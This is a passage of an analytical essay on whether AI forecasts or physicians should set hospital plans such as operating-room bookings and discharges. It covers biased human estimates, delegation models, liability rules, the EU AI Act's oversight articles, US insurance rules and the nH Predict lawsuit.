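Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, come closer to separating the two explanations. They studied 258 heart operations at a hospital where the cardiac service had one operating room for 690 minutes a day. The average reservation was 338 minutes, and the average operation took 367. Two average reservations (676 minutes) therefore fitted into the day, but two average operations (733 minutes) did not.

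A surgeon with an emergency patient has less need to give a short estimate, because the urgency already gets the patient into the room. If surgeons shorten their estimates on purpose, emergencies should overrun less often than other operations. Emergencies overran in 54% of cases, compared with 64% for the others, but only about 28 of the operations were emergencies, so chance could easily explain the gap. The evidence was stronger once the researchers accounted for the type of operation, the surgeon and how ill the patient was. They estimated that the forecasts behind the reservations were about 15% too short on average, with almost no bias for emergencies.

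That estimate depends on an assumption about costs. A reservation can be short because the forecast behind it is biased, or because the person booking minds idle time more than overtime, and we can't tell which from the reservation alone. Olivares and colleagues assumed that, in every operation, reserving a minute too few costs 75% more than reserving a minute too many. But emergency operations often happen at night or at weekends, when spare time costs the hospital little, so a generous reservation may be sensible whatever the surgeon's motives.

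Optimism probably contributes too. Operations that combined several procedures overran 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for single procedures. The researchers attribute the difference partly to overconfidence about complex work. But surgeons also have the most to gain from giving a short estimate when a case is long, so optimism doesn't explain all of the difference.

Wolters Kluwer's *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024) gives more detail on the pilot in which staff altered fewer of the record system's predicted times. Surgeons at three hospitals attended a virtual meeting, then received emails urging them to leave the predictions alone. The share of operations that ran longer than booked, beyond a set margin, fell from 38.9% to 31.8%, while the share that ran shorter hardly changed (19.2% and 20.2%). If the surgeons had been adding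 useful private information, fewer changes should have made the schedule less accurate. They seem to have mostly been shortening the times. The researchers mention two possible reasons, distrust of the predictions and a wish to fit in extra or urgent cases, but the figures can't distinguish between them.

The clearest evidence of motive comes from emergency departments. Chan (2016), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, compared a system in which a nurse assigned patients to physicians with one in which the physicians divided patients among themselves. Under the nurse's system, physicians kept patients longer when they expected more work to arrive. A patient's need for a bed does not depend on how many others are about to arrive, so neither optimism nor private information about the patient explains this well. The 2014 draft, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, describes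 the physicians as trying to look busier to avoid new patients.

In a hospital that forecasts discharges, such a physician could override "this afternoon" with "this evening" and then delay the discharge until evening, which would make her forecasting record look excellent.

People sometimes misreport to help others. In *Gaming the system to care for patients*, some Norwegian home-care nurses explain that they overstate how much time patients need so that they can attend to psychosocial needs and cope with unforeseen events. A manager who compared their estimates with measured times would find a bias. Whether that bias is a fault depends on the adequacy of the official allowance, and a manager under pressure to save money may not be the best judge of that.

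### When to let a biased expert decide

Economists call the party for whom a decision is made the principal, here the hospital, and the better-informed party the agent, here the surgeon. As before, $a$ is the AI's forecast and $u$ is the correction in minutes based on the surgeon's private information, which averages zero across patients. If the hospital uses the AI's forecast, the error is $u$, so the expected squared error is $S$, the variance of $u$.

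The surgeon takes $u$ into account, but she also adds a constant bias $b$ and a random error $e$ with mean zero and variance $N$. Her estimate is $a + u + b + e$, and her expected squared error is

$$E[(b+e)^2] = b^2 + 2b\,E[e] + E[e^2] = b^2 + N$$

The middle term vanishes because $e$ averages zero. The hospital should therefore let her decide if

$$b^2 + N < S$$

The rule is that her bias and inconsistency together must cause a smaller loss than ignoring what she knows would. It leaves out the 1,024 of variance that nobody can foresee, because that amount is the same whoever decides.

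In the earlier example, the loss is 576 if the AI decides alone, and the surgeon's random errors produce a loss of 500. An 18.5-minute bias, the average underestimate that Kwong and colleagues found, adds $18.5^2 \approx 342$ and brings her total to about 842, so the AI should decide. If the hospital corrects the bias, her loss falls to 500, slightly below the AI's. With random errors of this size, her loss stays at or below the AI's only if her bias is at most $\sqrt{76}$, or just under 9 minutes.

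The comparison changes as the AI receives more information:

| Typical effect of facts the AI lacks | Loss with the AI alone | Loss with the biased surgeon | Loss with her bias corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 900 | 842 | 500 |
| 24 minutes | 576 | 842 | 500 |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 842 | 500 |

She should decide in the first row despite her bias, but she should not decide in the last row even if she were unbiased. If the AI starts reading old operation reports and the hospital moves from the second row to the third, she loses her advantage over the AI, though she knows as much about her patients as before.

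The hospital could also ask for her estimate and let the AI set the plan, which reduced the loss to 268 in the earlier calculation. But that calculation assumed that she reports what she believes. A surgeon who learns that the hospital adds 18.5 minutes to her estimates can quote 18.5 minutes fewer. If the hospital expects this and adds more, her estimates gradually become meaningless.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal does better to delegate a decision than to consult in this way, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. On this reasoning, a hospital that mostly trusts its surgeons should let them set the times without giving a scheduler the power to refuse. Unlike many principals, a hospital finds out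 how long every operation took, so it can notice if a surgeon quotes 40 minutes too few for years.

### How requiring a human can make decisions worse

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies choices between two actions, such as holding an intensive-care bed for a patient or releasing it. The hospital and the physician both see the AI's probability that the patient will need the bed, but only the physician sees an additional sign, good or bad. Both want to hold the bed if the patient will need it and release it otherwise, but they may weigh the two errors differently.

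Suppose the hospital loses 1 if it holds a bed that goes unused and 4 if a needed bed is missing. It wants to hold the bed whenever the chance that it will be needed is above 20%. The surgeon would like the bed for her next patient, so she holds it only above 40%. The AI forecasts a 45% chance. If the hospital acts on this forecast, it holds the bed and its expected loss is 0.55, because there is a 55% chance that nobody will use the bed. The table shows what happens if the surgeon decides instead and good and bad signs are equally likely.

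| Her private information | Probability after a good or a bad sign | What she does | Expected cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 42% or 48% | Holds the bed either way | 0.55 |
| Moderate | 30% or 60% | Releases it after a good sign | 0.80 |
| Strong | 10% or 80% | Releases it after a good sign | 0.30 |

With moderate information, she releases the bed at 30%, where the hospital would still hold it. She knows more than in the first row, but the hospital is worse off. With strong information, she and the hospital would make the same choice after either sign, and both benefit from her knowledge. Xu proves more generally that delegation strictly helps only if the physician's two possible conclusions fall on opposite sides of both the hospital's threshold and her own.

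A hospital that can choose case by case avoids the loss in the middle row by acting on the AI's forecast. A rule that a human must always decide takes that choice away. Xu shows that handing over the decision is strictly worse at some forecasts, unless the two thresholds are identical or a private sign can settle the matter. The result doesn't establish how common those forecasts are, and the human could still improve decisions on average. Xu treats Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as an example of this forced delegation. The article requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI, which could mean less than deciding every case.

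The physician in this model reasons perfectly, and the hospital knows her threshold and how good her information is. Real hospitals rarely know either, and Xu acknowledges that people's biases are hard to separate from their private information in the data. Xu also suggests that conflicting aims explain why people working with AI so often do worse than the AI alone. Conflicting aims may be one cause, but the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did a poor job of combining their judgment with the AI's even though they had no obvious stake in a wrong answer.

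Xu also finds that showing a physician the most accurate forecast can be worse than showing her none, because a mildly reassuring number may lead her to release a bed that the hospital would hold. The best AI for the hospital might therefore make its forecasts less precise in one direction. Xu warns that physicians who noticed this might stop trusting the AI, and they would have good reason to.

A physician can also have a stake in whether the AI is right. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, model someone who would rather be wrong together with the AI, and share the blame, than wrong alone. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and 60% of patients don't need a bed. She values a correct decision at 1, an error shared with the AI at −1 and an error made against its advice at −3. When the AI is right slightly less than 75% of the time, she uses both its advice and her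 own judgment, and about 81% of the decisions are correct. Once its accuracy passes 75%, she does best for herself by copying it, and the share of correct decisions drops to 75%. She then follows the AI even when it predicts that a patient needs a bed and she thinks not, although in those cases she is twice as likely as the AI to be right.

### Doctors who choose their own order

In *Discretionary Task Ordering* (2018), Ibanez and colleagues used 2.4 million scan readings to study radiologists' discretion over their schedules. Each doctor had a queue but could read scans out of order, and doctors tended to group similar scans and read the quick ones first. Because chance determined which scans each doctor was assigned, the researchers could estimate the effect of the reordering itself. It made the doctors less productive, particularly when they picked out the shortest tasks. Doctors did save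 time when similar scans happened to arrive together, but when they grouped the scans themselves, they lost more time than they gained.

According to Health Imaging, following the queue would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%. The more experienced doctors reordered more, though experience also reduced the resulting loss of productivity. The doctors may well have believed they were being efficient, so their reordering need not have been selfish. Exercising discretion takes time, as it does when a surgeon reviews every duration forecast. But productivity is only one measure of a good order, since a radiologist who moves a worrying scan to the front may slow the queue but help the patient.

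Pay is a more direct motive. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes a study by Bernardo Quiroga and colleagues of 2.1 million scans and 115 radiologists, who typically earned a fee for each scan they chose from a common pool. Low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved got results sooner, and higher-priority scans were more likely to be late. The radiologists did not deliberately put off medically urgent scans. The "expedited" class had the most delays. It includes scans for patients waiting to go home, so the delays may have hurt the hospital by keeping beds occupied.

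### Changing the estimate or the incentive

The delegation rule treats deliberate and innocent bias alike, but they call for different remedies. Adding time to the estimates works well if a surgeon is merely optimistic, but the amount should vary by case. If emergency estimates are unbiased, adding 18.5 minutes to them creates the same loss of 342 that the correction is meant to remove. A surgeon who shortens estimates on purpose can undo the correction by shortening them further, so the hospital has to keep comparing her bookings with her actual times.

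Feedback should help a surgeon who doesn't know that her estimates are short, but one who shortens them deliberately would learn only that somebody is looking. In the three-hospital pilot, one meeting and some emails cut the share of altered times by more than half. The meeting covered why everyone's schedule depends on reliable times, which may have influenced both kinds of surgeon. The results cover only the first five months.

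Sometimes the hospital can give the decision to people who see what the manager can't. When emergency physicians divided patients among themselves, stays were 11 to 15% shorter, according to Stanford FSI's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians*. A triage nurse is often in another room, but physicians working side by side can tell which of them is actually busy. For the radiologists, Quiroga's team suggests balancing workloads or showing each doctor only the scans that most need reading, which removes the temptation without changing the fees.

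Ercole argues that AI will do little about hidden beds unless it also changes who bears the burden of reporting them. Suppose reporting a bed brings a ward 5 units of extra work and 1 unit of benefit, so its staff lose 4 units by reporting it. AI that drafts discharge letters saves them the same work whether or not they report the bed, so they still lose 4 by reporting. If AI detects hidden beds 20% of the time and the penalty is 10 units, hiding a bed carries an expected penalty of 2, which is too small to offset the loss of 4, and staff may learn to hide beds better. But if the hospital commits in advance to sending a nurse with each new patient, and this reduces the extra work to less than 1 unit, staff gain by reporting the bed even if every other ward hides its beds. Ercole offers no hospital data, and the numbers here are only illustrative.

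The same idea could work for surgeons. If an overtime minute costs the hospital twice as much as an idle one, the hospital could deduct both from a surgeon's future room time in that ratio. She would then lose the least time by making the reservation that is best for the hospital, the 67th percentile of the durations she expects, and she would want to use everything she knows about the adhesions. But she would also gain by hurrying or turning away difficult patients. Emergency physicians already do something similar when their own time is at stake. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* (2015), Chan found that they accept fewer patients near the end of a shift, spend less time on those they accept and run up higher costs. Deducting the time from the whole surgical department would put less pressure on each surgeon to rush, but it would also give her less reason to give an honest estimate.

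## Accountability for the plan

A surgeon who loses room time after a bad estimate answers for it in a small way, but some plans do more harm than an overrun. Suppose a hospital releases an intensive-care bed because the AI puts the chance that a patient will need it at 10%, and the patient then deteriorates on an ordinary ward. His family will want someone to explain the decision and, if it was careless, to compensate them. The argument that a physician should therefore have the final say runs as follows:

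1. Someone must answer for a harmful plan.
2. An AI cannot, because nobody can sue it, discipline it or strike it off a medical register.
3. A licensed physician can.
4. So the physician should decide.

### Testing the argument

A harmful result doesn't prove that anyone planned badly. If overtime costs twice as much as idle time, even the best reservation will be too short for one operation in three. If a hospital punished every overrun, surgeons would soon book far too much time. Similarly, releasing a bed at a 10% risk will go wrong for one patient in ten, even if the risk estimate is accurate. A hospital can fairly hold people accountable for whether their plan was reasonable given what they knew or should have found out. To judge that afterwards, it needs a record of the forecast, the plan and the reason for any difference between them.

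Patients can't sue an AI, which is not a legal person, but they can sue the company that built it and the hospital that chose to use it. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, write that the developer is liable when an autonomous AI makes the medical decision, and the physician is liable when the AI only assists. On that view, the physician is liable because she has the final say, so her liability can't also be the reason for giving her the final say. If the hospital let the AI decide, the developer would be liable instead. The law may be less clear than this, because Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the question of who would be liable for AI errors remains largely unaddressed.

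The threat of losing her licence may deter a physician from carelessness better than a payment from the hospital's insurance would. That threat doesn't apply when the person setting the plan isn't a physician. The schedulers who book operating rooms at Duke have no medical licence to lose, and the hospital is already accountable for a badly booked room.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that whoever is accountable for a plan must have made it. Accountability in hospitals doesn't require this. A hospital is legally liable for the negligence of a nurse it employs, and a senior surgeon may be accountable for a trainee's work without having watched every stitch. They are accountable for choosing people well, supervising them and stopping them when something goes wrong. Someone could be accountable for an AI on the same terms without approving each forecast.

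It makes sense to hold the hospital and the developer liable for a model's recurring flaws, and the physician liable for ignoring something she knew about her own patient. Suppose a model used to plan discharges has a flaw that harms one patient in a thousand. A physician who plans for 200 patients a year will see such a case about once in five years and will probably think it was bad luck. A hospital that plans for 20,000 will see about 20 cases a year, enough to find a pattern if somebody looks. If a company owns the model, only the company can repair it. But the physician is the one likely to notice that a patient lives alone on the third floor.

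European law is moving towards holding developers liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective AI can claim compensation from its developer without proving carelessness. Member states must apply the directive to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injuries but not the overtime a hospital pays because of a wrong forecast.

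The main worry about holding institutions liable is that responsibility is shared so widely that nobody feels it. The developer can blame the hospital's data, the hospital can blame the software, and the patient's family has to prove a defect in a program they have never seen. Naming a responsible physician at least gives the family someone to ask. But a hospital could name someone to investigate and explain harmful plans without requiring that person to approve every plan in advance.

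### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stop the system.

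The article requires people to approve each output before it takes effect in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. For all other high-risk systems, including medical AI, the article requires that a human be able to intervene, and this difference appears deliberate.

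If an AI books 60 operations overnight and a manager can change any of them in the morning, a human can intervene in all 60 but may decide none. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* gives an example of even looser oversight, in which an AI sets pay rises and the overseer checks that the results as a whole stay within a defined level of parity, without examining individual decisions. A hospital could similarly check each month whether the AI's reservations were running short for one specialty. The forced delegation in Xu's model is therefore a stricter rule than Article 14.

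Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk AI, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Article 26 doesn't mention physicians. An experienced operating-room manager could qualify to oversee a schedule, while a physician with no time to look at the forecasts arguably would not.

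No hospital has to comply with either article yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Hospitals may need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

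#### Is a scheduling tool high-risk?

A tool that forecasts how long operations will take is probably not high-risk. One of the two ways it could qualify is by appearing on the Annex III list, whose closest entry covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and the triage of emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives draft examples, which count an AI that prioritizes patients in an emergency department as high-risk, but not one that schedules medical appointments or one that estimates healing time so that a hospital can manage its rooms and beds.

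The other way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is through product safety law. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Improving the efficiency of a service is not a safety function, but an efficiency tool can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The guidelines give the example of software that saves gas in a boiler but could cause a carbon monoxide leak if it failed.

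A duration forecast used only to reserve minutes seems to fall outside both. A forecast of discharge dates is harder to classify. If a company sells it for planning beds, it resembles the healing-time example. If the company also says it helps doctors judge when a patient is well enough to leave, the software may count as a medical device, and most medical devices other than the simplest need an outside assessment. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) says that the intended purpose decides the class, and that adding a clinician's review does not remove a system from the Annex III list. So a hospital can't avoid the Act's duties by giving a physician the final say.

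The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Fewer of the duties could also apply to medical devices. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a proposal to move those devices to a part of Annex I where most of the high-risk rules would not apply directly.

### American rules on who may refuse care

California law goes further than Article 14 in one kind of planning, where an insurer decides how much care to pay for. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. The AI may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether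 care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers cover people enrolled in Medicare, has similar federal rules. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. However, they had to reassess the patient before ending that care and could not end it based on the prediction alone.

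| Rule | What a human must do |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk AI | Be able to disregard, override or stop the AI |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed professional decides before an insurer denies, delays or modifies care |
| Medicare Advantage | A qualified professional reviews a refusal before the insurer issues it |

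Both American rules mainly restrict refusals. An insurer may let software approve a request for care, but a person must take responsibility for refusing one. Hospitals could do the same in their own planning. For example, an AI might lengthen a reservation on its own, but a person would have to agree before it cancelled a patient's operation or released an intensive-care bed. Staff would then review the decisions where a mistake does the most harm to a patient, although an AI that kept lengthening reservations would eventually harm the patients still waiting for a date.

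### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, depends on whether a person really decided the plan, which in this case is when the insurer stops paying for a patient's care. nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired in 2020, compares a patient who has left hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre with a database of earlier patients. It forecasts how long the patient will need to stay and a likely discharge date.

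The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One member, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family paid for about a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgment, knowing that it was often wrong. They allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed such refusals, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeeded.

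Those figures don't establish how many of all refusals were wrong. If 100,000 patients receive refusals and 0.2% of them appeal, there are 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, but nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 refusals. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the error rate among all refusals could be far below 90%, though it could still be high enough to harm thousands of people.

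UnitedHealth answers that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. By the company's account, physicians employed as medical directors make the adverse decisions.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a physician can sign a decision that the forecast has already determined. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. Suppose the forecast is 20 days and patients do need 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5 days. If the insurer treats this accurate forecast as a deadline with a 3% margin, it allows 20.6 days, which is too short for about 45% of patients. If the target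 applied only to each employee's average, staff could make more exceptions, but they would have to offset long stays with shorter ones.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The company's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without ruling on what Medicare should have covered. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true.

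The case also shows a weakness in requiring only that a physician decide. Lokken's treating physician had examined him and had information about his recovery that others lacked, but had no authority over payment. The medical director had that authority, but medical directors usually have never met the patient. The medical director's decision alone meets the requirement, so someone is accountable, but that person may lack the information that would improve the decision. SB 1120 and the Medicare rules are meant to bring that information into the decision by requiring the insurer to consider the treating physician's recommendation.

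Under the European Commission's draft examples, an AI that a local authority uses to ration hours of home care would be high-risk. An AI that a private health insurer uses to check claims can deprive a patient of as much care, but it would fall outside the entry on insurance, which covers only risk assessment and pricing.

### Following or rejecting a forecast that proves wrong

Liability affects how physicians plan before anything goes wrong. Suppose hospitals usually keep patients for two nights after a certain operation, but some patients would do better going home after one. Dai and Singh compare two legal rules for a physician whose patient comes to harm. The prevailing rule makes her liable if she departed from standard care, which here means a two-night stay. The other rule, which some writers expect to emerge as AI improves, makes the AI's recommendation the standard.

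| AI recommends | Physician chooses | Liable for harm if usual care is the standard | Liable for harm if the AI is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nights (usual) | Two nights | No | No |
| Two nights (usual) | One night | Yes | Yes |
| One night | Two nights | No | Yes |
| One night | One night | Yes | No |

Under current liability rules, the usual two-night stay is always the safe choice for the physician, even if she and the AI both think the patient should go home after one. The AI's advice can still be evidence in court, so she reduces her liability somewhat if she follows it when choosing an unusual plan. If the AI's advice becomes the legal standard, the safe choice is to copy it. That would discourage her from using what she alone knows about the patient, which is the best reason to consult her.

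Liability may also make physicians avoid a good AI. Suppose a physician is 95% sure that one night is right for a patient. If she consults the AI and then ignores a warning, the warning will count against her. An AI that is right 70% of the time would correctly contradict her in 3.5% of such cases ($0.05 \times 0.70$), and one that is right 95% of the time would do so in about 4.8%. The better AI produces more evidence against her, so in Dai and Singh's model she becomes less willing to consult it for such patients. She can't avoid the forecast when it appears in the record automatically, as Duke's does.

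#### What mock jurors do

Experiments suggest that jurors mix the two standards. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The scenarios varied in whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the physician followed its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of her. Jurors therefore seem less hostile to following an unusual recommendation than the prevailing scheme implies.

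Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite worry, that a physician might overrule an AI that turns out to be right. Their participants read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When the story involved no AI, about 56% sided with the patient. That rose to 73% when an AI had found the bleed. It was 50% when the AI had missed it too, though the difference from 56% could be due to chance. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

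This gives some support to Lagziel and Tsodikovich's assumption that being wrong against the AI's advice is worse for a physician than being wrong along with it. Reading a short vignette is much less demanding than sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, and neither experiment concerned a schedule. But a physician can fear real juries without knowing how they behave. If she expects harsher blame for overriding the AI, she may keep a 120-minute reservation that she knows is too short.

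#### When liability changes the AI itself

Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, also consider the company that builds the AI. They start from an American rule, in force since 2024, that bars healthcare providers receiving federal funds from discriminating through the tools they use to support care decisions. When the health department proposed the rule, it said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed, but might be liable for decisions they made relying on them.

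In the model, the AI is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, perhaps because the company has less data about them. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation for one of these patients faces a liability cost $\ell$. Let $\rho$ be the AI's accuracy for the group and $b$ the benefit of the right treatment. If we leave aside fees and the cost of using the AI, following it is worth $\rho b - (1-\rho)\ell$ to her. Relying on her own first choice is worth her confidence in it times $b$. She therefore consults the AI only if

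$$\text{her confidence} < \rho - (1-\rho)\frac{\ell}{b}$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the physician faces no liability, she consults it whenever she is less than 80% sure. If the liability is half the benefit of the right treatment, she consults it only when she is less than 70% sure. When she is 75% sure about a disadvantaged patient, she now relies on her own judgment, although the AI would be right more often. She would still consult the AI for a patient from the other group, so a rule against discrimination has led her to treat the two patients differently.

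Raising the liability further can reverse this, because the company wants physicians to use its product. If the liability rose to equal the full benefit, the threshold with the old AI would fall to 60%. But if the company responded by improving accuracy for the disadvantaged group to 90%, the threshold would return to 80%. In Luan and colleagues' full model, use of the AI for disadvantaged patients likewise falls at first as liability rises, then recovers as the company invests in accuracy for them or makes the AI equally accurate for everyone.

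In the model, simply requiring equal accuracy can also harm both groups. The company may meet the requirement largely by letting accuracy fall for the advantaged group, and a physician who earns a fee for using AI may then rely on it where she shouldn't. The model leaves out malpractice and assumes that the physician knows how accurate the AI is for each group, which few physicians do. It still weakens the accountability argument. Holding the physician accountable for the AI improves it only if the pressure on her is strong enough to influence the company, and moderate pressure may just stop her from using it.

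### What the American Medical Association asks for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of American physicians, published a framework in August 2026 on what should remain the physician's job. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) names five enduring responsibilities:

- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgment
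- leading the evolution of medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes training new physicians

In the framework, accountability is part of clinical judgment. Patients, it claims, will keep relying on physicians for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. The framework gives no argument for this claim and doesn't discuss whether a hospital or a developer could be accountable for a decision instead.

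The framework does not require physicians to have the final say over every plan. It says they should apply their judgment "where they create the greatest value for patients" and help determine which responsibilities should stay with them and which colleagues, patients or technology can safely support. A hospital could follow it and still let an AI set routine reservations, if physicians helped make that decision. The organizers started with a stricter idea. The Digital Medicine Society (2026), the AMA's partner in the project, listed physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" among the objectives of a planning meeting in May, but the published framework calls them enduring instead.

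The AMA is firmer on insurance. According to an AMA press release, its members adopted a policy in June opposing autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians' review of coverage decisions. They also want insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind refusals, and they want the software audited regularly. Audits would catch recurring flaws that a physician reviewing one refusal at a time would miss.

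A professional body has an obvious interest in concluding that its members are indispensable, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong. Owens reports on an opposing article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and others. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, of medicine's cognitive tasks by 2030, and warn that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine. He is surely right, but booking an operating room is an even smaller part of that practice than performing a diagnostic test.

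### Blame without control

The accountability argument assumes that the person who answers for a plan could have changed it. When that isn't true, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led the operators to believe that a stuck-open valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them.

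A surgeon could end up in a similar position. Suppose she has ten minutes between operations to approve 30 forecasts for the following week, or 20 seconds for each. One of them is far too short because the AI misread a procedure code, and a patient is harmed when the team has to rush. She formally had the final say, but the hospital gave her no realistic chance to use it and can still point to her signature approving the reservation.

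Ben Green makes a related objection to laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, a claim that depends on how often reviewers catch errors. The policies then make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, since a human is supposedly there to correct them, and shift responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the employees who work with it.

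One reply is that physicians already answer for decisions based on things they can't inspect. A surgeon doesn't check the chemistry of a blood test, and she normally isn't negligent if she relies on a result with a laboratory error that no reasonable surgeon would have noticed. The law could treat forecasts the same way. This works well as long as courts know what a reasonable physician would have noticed in the time she had. The mock jurors' reaction to the radiologist suggests that courts may depart from this standard once everyone knows that the AI was right.

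Another reply is to give physicians real control. Article 26 helps because it requires authority and support as well as competence. Where it applies, a hospital that allows 20 seconds per forecast would have trouble showing that it had supported the reviewer, and her signature would become evidence against the hospital too. But the article probably won't cover the scheduling tools that produce most of these forecasts, and extra review time costs money. Reviewing 20,000 forecasts a year at two minutes each would take about 670 hours of physicians' time.

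Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision in question and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case. For a hospital, this might mean testing whether surgeons' overrides make reservations more accurate before relying on surgeons as the safeguard. If they don't, the hospital could still ask surgeons for facts about their patients, but its managers would be accountable for the number of minutes reserved.

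## Ethical reasons for a human decision

Many people would object to an AI deciding when a frail man goes home from hospital, even if it could forecast outcomes as well as anyone could and the law already made hospitals and developers pay for every careless plan. Those conditions would remove the accuracy and legal reasons for a physician's final say, so if these people have a good reason to object, it is an ethical one.

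A perfect forecast here means one that gives the right probability of each outcome, based on everything anyone could know. It doesn't show which outcome will happen, so a plan that relies on it can still turn out badly.

### What a forecast leaves out

Economists separate two things a person needs to make a choice under uncertainty: how likely each outcome is under each option, and how much the person values each outcome. Bundorf and Polyakova (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 3*, call these prediction and preferences. A perfect forecast would supply the prediction but not the preferences.

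Take two men in their eighties who are recovering from pneumonia on the same ward. Each lives with a frail wife who would have to help him out of bed at night. Each could go home on Friday, or wait until Monday, when a home-care service can start. The AI's forecast is perfect, and it is the same for both couples:

| | Home on Friday | Home on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Extra nights at home | 3 | 0 |
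| Chance that he returns to hospital within a month | 12% | 8% |
| Chance that his wife injures herself helping him | 7% | 2% |

The first man can't sleep on the ward. He and his wife have coped with worse, and they want him home. The second man also misses home, but his wife has told a nurse that she is terrified of dropping him. Suppose both couples think a return to hospital would be as bad as 20 extra nights on the ward, but the first couple think an injury to the wife would be as bad as 30 extra nights, and the second couple think it would be as bad as 100.

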